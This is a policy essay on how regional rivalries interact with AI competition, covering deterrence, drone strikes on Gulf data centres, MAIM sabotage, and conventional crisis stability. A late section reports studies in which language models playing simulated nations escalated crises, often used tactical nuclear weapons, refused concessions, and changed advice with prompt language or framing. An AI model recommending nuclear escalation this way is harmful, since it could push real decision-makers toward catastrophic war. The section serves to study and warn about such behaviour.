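They might not be helpless, because both have nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, James Fearon argues that AGI won't overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. Delaney similarly thinks that dozens of warheads from a large arsenal could survive an AI-assisted attempt to disable it. This is less reassuring for countries with small arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the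 start of 2025 India had about 180 warheads, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 50, compared with about 600 for China. If an American system could find and destroy 95 percent of an arsenal, China would keep about 30 warheads and North Korea two or three. North Korea therefore has reason to fear an American breakthrough earlier than China does, even though it has no AI project worth sabotaging.

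A regional state that builds its own models matters more to deterrence if AI progress is slower. Suppose the ability to plan a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid costs $20 billion when an American developer first reaches it. If the cost of that same capability falls tenfold a year, a state with $500 million can afford it after about 19 months. If the cost falls only threefold a year, that takes about three years and four months. By then the Americans will have better models and probably better defences, but Pakistan's grid may be no safer, so an Indian model that doesn't worry the United States could still alarm Pakistan.

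How much regional builders matter also depends on open weights. If Chinese companies keep publishing models half a year behind the frontier, Pakistan will have the same capability before India has finished building it, and India's project will add little to the danger. But if developers or their governments start keeping dangerous abilities out of published models, a state that can train its own will have an advantage its neighbour can't download, and regional builders will matter more.

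Nuclear weapons followed roughly this course. India tested a device in 1974, 29 years after the first American test. Pakistan sped up its own programme in response and tested weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India had tested again. Both countries were decades behind the frontier of bomb design, but they were still competing with each other, and the United States was concerned enough to impose sanctions on both. Pakistan would probably have no bomb if it had no conflict with India.

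The comparison with nuclear weapons fits biological weapons better than cyberattacks. A bomb made to a 1945 design can still destroy a city, and a pathogen designed with an old AI model is as deadly as ever, but an old cyberattack may fail against a patched network. Fearon thinks AGI could put weapons of mass destruction within many more people's reach. In that case, regional builders would matter to Washington and Beijing as well as to each other. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would then need to be accompanied by something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India, Pakistan and Israel never signed.

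People disagree about whether slow progress would be safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it would give states and societies a chance to adapt. Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate. Kreps's worry seems stronger for regional states, since slow progress would also give them dangerous projects to miscalculate about.

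### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

A country can also host another state's data centres. The UAE has gone furthest. In May 2025 its president and Donald Trump unveiled a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42 leads the project. The first part, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is to cost $30 billion.

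On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli war on Iran began, Iran retaliated with drone strikes on several targets in the Gulf, including data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain were damaged that month, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. AWS said at the time that the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water used to put out fires had caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

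Reuters counts one damaged data centre in Bahrain, while Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports damage across several availability zones and says the whole Bahrain region is effectively offline. An availability zone is one or more data centres with their own power and cooling, and AWS divides each region into several so that customers can survive the loss of one. The accounts probably differ because Reuters was counting buildings hit in March, while Haranas described the state of the region in mid-September. A zone can also fail without a direct hit if it loses power or network connections. The wider damage better explains the outage, because losing a single building should not put a whole region out of service.

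The extent of the data loss is also somewhat unclear. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* and Haranas's opening summary both place the loss in the UAE and Bahrain. But the AWS statement that Haranas quotes covers only one of the three zones in the UAE, where the company has given up on recovering data that customers stored nowhere else. Data loss in the UAE is therefore certain, but it is less clear how much data is permanently lost in Bahrain, where the AWS region is out of service.

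Most customers restored their systems in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS is replacing the damaged equipment and promised more news in the coming months. More than six months after the strikes, one site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story republished by MSN.

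In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people told Reuters that the map was accurate, although the location had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend nearly the opposite, building AI data centres far from anything else worth defending.

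The strikes are good evidence that a regional state can put large data centres out of action for months with fairly cheap weapons. That supports MAIM's claim about capability, which critics had doubted mainly for attacks on American soil. The strikes are much weaker evidence about AGI. AWS sells storage and computing to banks, shops and government offices, and nobody has shown that a frontier training run was under way in any of the buildings. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun. Its stated reason would have applied equally to a company that supplied the American army with trucks, and it made no demand about AI research.

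The war also removed the usual restraint. American and Israeli aircraft were already bombing Iran, so R, as defined earlier, was small. A government at peace would have had to start a war to do the same thing.

The recovery is a rough guide to how a training run would fare after a strike. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and if they store one on another continent, they lose only the work since that copy. But they also need chips to continue the run. A bank can rent a few servers in Frankfurt within hours, while a developer that loses a gigawatt of chips might wait months for another cluster of that size. OpenAI plans to take one gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, which is a fifth of the site and equal to more than half of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. If OpenAI ever trained frontier models there, Iran could delay them by striking the campus, even without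 any AI of its own.

The American presence in the Gulf probably did more to draw Iran's attacks than Iran's rivalry with the Gulf monarchies did. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, though it was on fairly good terms with Qatar. Israel's rivalry with Iran also mattered more than the Gulf rivalry, because it helped to start the war in which Iran then hit data centres in two other countries. A regional conflict therefore did make the difference, since the same data centres would have been safe from Iran in Finland, but the host states were not the main parties to it.

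### Whether the Gulf's plans suffered

Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single site. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and two of the sources mentioned putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Frontier data centres would still be hard to bury, because a gigawatt of AI chips needs far more space and cooling than military records do.

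G42 answered that work was going ahead as planned and that it continuously reviews the details, and OpenAI said it was making good progress. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease and that the deal appeared to have stalled. In November, OpenAI signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Lee (2026) adds in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's data-centre company has finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is preparing for the next phase.

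Most of these reports are compatible. Reuters expected the first phase to continue with some changes, and finished buildings are better evidence than press statements. The other four gigawatts are in doubt, and the missing lease is a bad sign, though OpenAI may have commercial reasons for waiting that are unrelated to drones. The new agreements show that the relationship has survived, but an Abu Dhabi fund can invest in OpenAI wherever OpenAI puts its chips.

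The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. If the same rate held in Abu Dhabi, a one-year delay to four gigawatts of data centres would cost over $20 billion. Carnegie ranks the United States and the UAE as the most competitive places to build, largely because projects there move fastest. It estimates that the UAE would drop to fourth if war delayed construction by a year and a half. Abu Dhabi would still rank ahead of most other places a developer might choose.

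### Data centres as hostages

The Emirates are trying to make their data centres harder to hit, while some researchers want governments to make data centres easier to hit. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Each country would put new data centres where the other could destroy them in response to cheating. The American ones would be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, explains that an attack there could kill no one, while one on American or Chinese soil might start a world war. The chips could also be made to stop working unless the rival kept sending them an encrypted signal.

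*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies very rapid AI progress, raises several difficulties with the deal, under which developers would stop improving their software but keep adding chips. By 2033 the world would have about a hundred times as much compute. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence recursion five times faster, one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. A government that spent a few days checking its evidence might act too late. It would also know that destroying the other side's data centres would mean losing its own, so it might prefer to race.

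The essay also considers Europe as an example of a third power at the frontier. Some European data centres would have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach, so the United States would depend on China to destroy the ones it could not reach itself. The same problem would arise if South Korea or India reached the frontier, and South Korea would be unlikely to welcome an arrangement that left its data centres within range of North Korea.

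Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the AI 2040 plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient locations when they are sovereign states that would bargain over security guarantees and access to technology. Friedman also doubts that vulnerability produces stability.

The Gulf strikes add a practical difficulty. A site that China can easily destroy may be easy for others to destroy too, including Iran, which was not a party to any American promise about AI. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, which limits who else could attack, but Abu Dhabi would be a very poor choice. The host may also try to defend the site. After one attack the Emirates began planning interceptors and jamming equipment, which a host would have to give up under the plan. And destroying a site works as a penalty only if the owner can't move its work elsewhere, whereas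 most of Amazon's customers moved theirs.

### Suppliers of scarce components

Chatham House advises middle powers to specialise in one part of the AI supply chain and become indispensable there. South Korea has done that with high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. If it stopped exports, developers could keep using their existing chips, so the effect would be slow at first. But if the total compute in use grows about 2.5 times a year, as quarterly chip sales have, a one-year stoppage would leave the world with 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had.

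No other regional state covered here has power over frontier training comparable to South Korea's. But cutting off memory exports would hit American and Chinese developers alike, because the Nvidia chips that China buys contain the same kind of memory, and it would ruin some of South Korea's largest companies. Micron, an American competitor, would expand as fast as it could. The threat is also useless against recursive self-improvement already in progress on existing chips.

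South Korea's rivalry with the North makes the threat even less credible. Seoul relies on American troops and the American nuclear guarantee, so it can't easily withhold a vital component from Washington. The rivalry also puts the supply of that component at risk. The memory factories are within range of North Korean missiles, and a war on the peninsula could slow frontier training everywhere for a year or more. Hendrycks and Khoja count the fragile chip supply chain as a point in favour of MAIM because it makes sabotage easy, but it also means that a Korean war over something other than AI could accidentally set back both superpowers' projects.

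### Regional states as attackers

MAIM was designed with great powers in mind, but some of its supporters think weaker states may be quicker to attack. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project because Russia can't compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja add that such a state might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The same reasoning may apply to Iran and North Korea, which are even less able to compete than Russia.

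Regional states have plenty of practice at preventive attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and it has killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. These attacks between regional enemies are the best reason to think that Israel would attack an Iranian AI project if it feared one. They also support MIRI's point that sabotage tends to delay a project without ending it. After losing its reactor, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb.

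India and Pakistan, by contrast, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January they exchange lists of the sites. The agreement has survived several crises, including the fighting of May 2025. Each government apparently decided that leaving the other's reactors alone was safer than threatening them. Exchanging similar lists of data centres would be an obvious measure for the two to try, and it would move them away from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

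Attacking an American or Chinese project is much harder for all of these states, because nearly all the important sites are outside the range of their conventional weapons. North Korea has missiles that could reach the United States, but Washington would have to assume that they carried nuclear warheads. Delaney lists a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could damage electronics over a wide area, as the most extreme form of sabotage. North Korea could in theory attempt this, but the regime would be unlikely to survive the response.

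Cyberattacks are far more plausible. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, so they can get into well-funded companies. But a hacker who can corrupt a model can often copy it too. A state with no frontier model would gain more from stealing one than from delaying someone else's, provided the state had enough chips to run it. Regional hackers are therefore more likely to spread frontier capabilities than to slow their development.

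Sabotaging American AI developers would also mainly benefit China, their closest competitor, rather than the regional state that carried it out. An attack that set all American developers back by six months would bring China nearly level. Iran might well prefer a Chinese lead to an American one, but it would still face a superpower with AI it couldn't match.

### Clients of the great powers

Most regional states will probably depend on one of the superpowers for advanced AI. The UAE has already chosen the United States, agreeing to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips.

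In a separate essay, Forethought takes a more hopeful view of this position than the Vassal's Wager does. It advises liberal democracies such as South Korea and Britain not to build frontier models, since they would struggle to catch up, but to exploit Washington's need for their help against China. They could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, use so much American AI that cutting them off would be costly, and be ready to sell chips or chip-making equipment to China if Washington refused. Later they could demand the means to destroy American data centres, for use if the United States broke its word.

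The essay admits that a threat to supply China is far outside what governments would now consider. The threat is also much less credible from a state with a dangerous neighbour, because a regional rivalry weakens a client state in any bargain with its patron. Britain could perhaps risk a quarrel with Washington over AI, but South Korea would be risking its defence against the North, and Israel its arms supply.

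Regional rivalries can affect who fears a patron's AI. Iran has reason to worry about an American superintelligence whatever Israel does, but it has more reason because Washington might share the results with Israel. Pakistan would have the same worry about India getting an American system, and India about Pakistan getting a Chinese one. Each regional conflict gives another government a reason to want the leading project stopped, though most of these governments can do little to stop it themselves.

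A deal between Washington and Beijing would have to settle what AI each may supply to its clients. The two could agree to slow frontier training and still keep supplying India and Pakistan with models they had already built. Those models could matter much more to an Indian or Pakistani general than the ones the deal had prevented.

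## What imported and open-weight AI does to conventional stability

An Indian or Pakistani general doesn't need a frontier model to find targets, guide drones or sort intercepted messages. Using AI for these tasks can still make war more or less likely by changing conventional stability, which has two parts. Crisis stability means that neither rival gains from striking first with non-nuclear weapons when war already looks possible. Arms-race stability means that neither gains from a rapid build-up in peacetime.

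One system can reduce the pressure to buy weapons but increase the pressure to strike first in a crisis, or do the reverse. Suppose India buys software that finds Pakistani missile launchers in satellite pictures. In peacetime it could keep Indian planners from buying weapons to counter launchers that don't exist. In a crisis the same pictures would show the Indian air force where to aim, and Pakistan's generals would know it. Air defences can have the opposite effects. They make a first strike less rewarding, but the rival may respond by buying enough drones and missiles to overwhelm them.

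### When waiting is better than striking first

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a reissue of a book from 1960, describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Two armies can be in the same position if surprise gives an advantage. Schelling turns this into a game, with these payoffs for either of two evenly matched rivals:

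| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | −h |
| Strike | h | 0 |

Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war that both start at once is worth 0. A side that strikes while the other waits gets h, and its victim gets −h. As long as h is less than 1, neither side has a reason to attack unless it fears that the other will.

Let p be the chance that the rival attacks anyway, perhaps because of a false alarm or a disobedient commander. Waiting then yields (1 − p) − p × h on average, and striking yields (1 − p) × h. Waiting is the better choice as long as

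p < 1 − h

Suppose each side puts p at 20 percent:

| Situation | h | Value of waiting | Value of striking | Waiting is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 50% |
| AI makes surprise attacks more effective | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 15% |
| AI improves both sides' defences | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 70% |

When AI raises h to 0.85, striking becomes the better choice for both sides, even though neither government has become more aggressive and both would still prefer peace. The resulting war is worth 0 to each. If AI improves both sides' defences instead, each can tolerate a much higher risk of attack.

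The shift from waiting to attacking is sudden. Schelling asked whether mutual fear would build gradually, with each side's worry adding to the other's, and found that in this game it doesn't. With p at 20 percent, both sides wait until h passes 0.8, and then both attack. Years of calm are therefore poor evidence that a balance will stay safe while weapons are improving.

Schelling also concludes that a state can gain by making its own surprise attacks less likely to succeed, even if that means paying for its enemy's warning system. If better radar on both sides cut the success rate of surprise attacks to 60 percent, the expected gain would fall from 0.85 to 0.51, and waiting would again be better for any p below 49 percent.

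The payoffs here are invented, and real governments know neither h nor p. The game is useful mainly because it separates two ways AI can do harm, by increasing the gain from a surprise attack or by making an attack seem more likely.

### What AI does to surprise and to fear

Faster targeting gives an attacker more to gain from surprise. If systems like Maven speed up planning as much as Palantir says, a defender gets less warning from the enemy's preparations, though crews still have to load bombs and move aircraft. The defender may then feel pressure to prepare early. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, points out that even routine preparations for war can conflict with political efforts to prevent it.

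Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes six minutes to arrive and analysts need four to confirm the radar track, leaders have two minutes to decide. Software that confirms the track in one minute leaves them five. The extra minutes help only if people get to use them. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that speed makes a threat of punishment more credible but undermines reassurance if nobody can halt the punishment once it begins.

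Cheap unmanned weapons lower the cost of a first attack. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in lorries, drove them close to Russian air bases and attacked the bombers there. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and half of those destroyed. Twelve days later Israel began a war with Iran, partly using drones that its agents had reportedly smuggled into the country. Both attacks depended much more on months of secret preparation than on AI, but they show how much damage cheap weapons can do before the victim has dispersed its forces.

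Cheap drones can also make a first strike less rewarding. Ten thousand drones in sheds all over a country are much harder to destroy than 40 fighters at three air bases, and a state that could still retaliate after being attacked has less reason to strike first.

How drones affect an arms race depends on what it costs to counter them. Suppose each extra dollar one side spends on drones leads its rival to spend m dollars on defences, and each of those dollars leads the first side to spend k more dollars on drones. The increases shrink with each round if m × k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. An Iranian Shahed drone costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, and a Patriot interceptor around $4 million. If m is 3 and k is 0.5, their product is 1.5, and spending rises until one side can't afford to continue. Ukraine now shoots down many such drones with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand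 dollars each. If these interceptors cut m to 0.8, the product falls to 0.4 and spending levels off.

Better surveillance exposes forces that used to survive by hiding, such as mobile missile launchers. A small vision model can search far more pictures than a room of analysts. The same pictures can reassure a government that its rival's army is still in barracks, which lowers p. But Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI could also become a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective. This is plausible for regional rivals, which have few satellites, because a decoy that fools the software costs much less than another satellite.

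Untested software can make an attack seem more likely than it is. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) recounts a case from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew how the system could fail and correctly reported a malfunction. Nazir and Imtiaz worry that an official who receives a 94 percent probability of attack from an opaque model would find it much harder to recognize a false alarm.

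Even accurate warning software can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose that software detects 94 percent of real preparations for an attack and raises a false alarm on 6 percent of ordinary days, and that the enemy is preparing an attack on one day in a thousand. Only about 1.5 percent of the alarms will be real. If a second, equally accurate system makes its mistakes independently, about 20 percent of the alarms raised by both will be real. But two systems built on the same downloaded model will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second adds little.

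Nazir and Imtiaz describe one remedy, which is to design warning systems so that odd readings slow the process down. People have sometimes slowed down without such a system. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan tracked it, held its fire and complained the next day. Holding fire would have been harder in the middle of a crisis, and if the response had been automatic, nobody would have had that choice.

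Finally, neither side can easily judge how good the other's software is. A photograph of an air base shows how many aircraft it has but not what software they run. A planner may assume the rival's software is good and buy more weapons, or assume it is poor and start a war against an enemy that turns out to be ready. Lonergan adds that secrecy makes it hard to deter a rival by showing off AI. Uncertainty can restrain an attacker that needs to be sure of success, but it does little to stop an overconfident one.

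### The same download in unequal armies

When both sides can download the same model, neither gains an advantage from the model itself, and each can test software like its rival's at home. That should calm an arms race in models, but it does less for crisis stability, where the danger depends on how well surprise works. Even two equal armies can each tolerate a p of only 15 percent when h is 0.85 on both sides.

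Equal access to a model doesn't make rival armies equally capable either. Suppose one army finds 60 percent of enemy targets and its rival finds 20 percent, and each correctly identifies 60 percent of what it finds. Out of every hundred targets, the first can attack 36 and the second 12. If a shared model raises identification to 90 percent, the first can attack 54 and the second 18. The ratio is still three to one, but the gap has grown from 24 targets to 36. It grows further if better data or organisation lets the first army get more out of the model.

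Countries also adopt open models at different speeds. Acen (2025), in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, finds that many Asian countries are still in the early stages of bringing AI into their forces. Some security analysts, Acen reports, fear this will lead to uneven military capabilities. Acen doesn't measure the gap, but the worry is reasonable for pairs such as India and Pakistan, where one side has far more engineers.

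In cyber operations, a shared model can create pressure to act early. If Israel finds a flaw in Iranian software with a model that Iran also has, Iran may find and patch the same flaw a week later, so Israel has an incentive to exploit it before then.

Sometimes only one rival can buy a system. American law requires Washington to preserve Israel's military edge over its neighbours, and Iran can't buy American weapons. Suppose that India buys a system that raises its gain from a surprise attack to 0.85 and Pakistan can't match it, so Pakistan's gain stays at 0.5. In the same game, India would wait if p were below about 23 percent, and Pakistan would wait if p were below about 37 percent. But if p were 30 percent, Pakistan would know that India was about to strike, and would do better to strike at once than to wait and lose 0.85. Waiting is therefore safe for both only if p is below about 23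 percent.

That is worse than the original 50 percent but better than the 15 percent that applies when both sides have the system. Matching a rival's purchase can make both countries less safe if the purchase is a weapon for surprise attack. This conclusion would change if the system made a successful attack worth more to India than peace. India would then want to attack however peaceful Pakistan seemed, and a matching purchase by Pakistan might prevent the war if it threatened heavy retaliation.

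One-sided defences are usually safer. If India alone bought defences that cut both its losses from a surprise attack and Pakistan's gain to 0.2, both countries could tolerate a p of more than 60 percent. The exception is a defence that could stop most of Pakistan's retaliation after an Indian first strike, because it would make that strike more attractive.

Purchases also take years to arrive, which gives the rival time to act first. In 1955 Egypt announced a large purchase of Soviet-designed arms from Czechoslovakia. Israel attacked Egypt in October 1956, together with Britain and France, partly because it feared the military balance would turn against it once Egypt's army had learned to use the new weapons. Two rivals can download an open-weight model on the same day, so there is no delivery delay to exploit, though one may still take years longer than the other to connect the model to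 its sensors.

### Language models in simulated crises

Armies could also ask a language model what to do in a crisis. In an early test, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4, make decisions for nations in a simulated world. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at the start, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Those models are several generations old, but newer ones have also escalated in simulations.

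In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

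Tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons appeared in 95 percent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight concessions. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other reduced its violence only 25 percent of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because the accident rule had made GPT-5.2's choice more violent.

The effect of deadlines matters most for crisis stability. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is worrying for any army that plans to use faster software to speed up its decisions.

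*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and simpler test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models responded by choosing from a fixed list of actions. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

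Given the results from Jensen and colleagues, Nazir and Imtiaz go too far in taking Payne's games as proof that AI systems don't observe the taboo on nuclear weapons. Much of the difference between the two sets of results could come from the length of the games. Payne's lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had a 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, that would happen at least once in nearly half of the games. The rest of the difference probably comes from opponents provoking each other and from scenarios that made losing look disastrous.

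The models' answers in the benchmark also varied with the country they were advising. Nuclear threats or attacks made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States, with Israel and India close to the American figure. Jensen and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily bias, since some countries, including Pakistan, do threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. A model may have learned that doctrine. But an Indian officer who used one to predict Pakistan's behaviour could end up more frightened than the situation justified, which would raise p.

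Five of the eight models have open weights, and they behaved very differently. GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 threatened nuclear force most often, while Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 chose nuclear threats and attacks least often. GLM also refused to cooperate in 72 percent of its answers about arms control, compared with 41 percent for ERNIE. An army's choice of open-weight model could therefore affect the advice it gets about crises and arms races. However, the fixed list of answers left out conditional cooperation, which the models often proposed when they could write their own.

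People escalate in such exercises too. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as American students in four exercises, including one about the Middle East. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The models' explanations were mostly about avoiding escalation, so a reassuring explanation does not guarantee a mild recommendation. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second.

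Small changes in a prompt can greatly affect how much a model escalates. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) ran 3,604 games about Greenland with eight models. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised possible American coercion, while prompts about international law and self-determination brought escalation back near its usual level.

The language of the prompt can also change some models' advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch nuclear weapons at a defenceless opponent in a game they were already winning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese. Two rivals using the same model might therefore get different advice because their staffs work in different languages. But Touchent did not test Hindi, Urdu, Persian, Hebrew or Korean. The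 open-weight DeepSeek and Mistral models also launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every language and situation tested.

These experiments are weak evidence of how often a real command would escalate, because no officers argued with the models and no country was at risk. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) likewise does not apply the results of its games directly to states. The models' inconsistency is more informative than the escalation rates, because it would be a problem in any headquarters. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a question about escalation, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers for 24 percent of prompts, an inconsistency that a staff officer who asked only once would not notice.

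Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two that haven't are Israel and North Korea, both of which have regional rivals. In the other seven, an AI model can still shape the assessments and options that reach the people in control. Their statements also don't cover conventional strikes.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

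Between the two Koreas, regional competition in AI affects nuclear as well as conventional stability. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but its Kill Chain plan calls for conventional strikes on North Korean missiles before they can launch. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. Software that helps South Korea find launchers therefore affects the risk of nuclear war, and such software needs only a good vision model and enough pictures.

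Suppose that North Korea has 40 mobile launchers and that South Korea has a 90 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. On average four would survive, and the chance that none would survive is about 1.5 percent. South Korea couldn't rely on such a strike, but North Korea would expect to lose nine-tenths of its launchers if it waited. Better targeting can therefore give North Korea a strong reason to fire early, even when it falls far short of making South Korea safe. Decoys would reduce the pressure to fire early. If each launcher had three convincing decoys and South Korea had 80 missiles, about half of the launchers would survive even if every missile hit its target.

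India or Pakistan could threaten the other's nuclear forces by accident. Some of their aircraft and missiles can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and Nazir and Imtiaz warn that missile systems in the region can look alike to sensors. If India's software mislabelled a nuclear launcher as conventional, an Indian strike might destroy it. On 10 May 2025 India hit Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. No public evidence shows that India meant to threaten the arsenal, but Pakistani officers couldn't rule that out during the attack.

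The two countries agreed to a ceasefire later that day. Their military operations chiefs arranged it by phone, so Nazir and Imtiaz are too harsh when they write that the countries have no crisis hotline worthy of the name. Russia didn't use nuclear weapons either after Ukraine's drones hit bombers that can carry them. A conventional attack on nuclear forces clearly doesn't always bring a nuclear response. But confidence in that restraint could encourage attacks. Governments that expect nuclear weapons to prevent a large war may feel freer to start a small one, and the prospect of quick, precise strikes with AI makes a small war more tempting.

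Israel has nuclear weapons and Iran does not. Israel's conventional advantage let it attack Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The attack set Iran's programme back but also gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb. The Gulf comes closest to a purely conventional rivalry, because neither Iran nor the Arab monarchies have nuclear weapons. Even there, Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, and it is unclear whether the pact extends to Pakistan's nuclear weapons.
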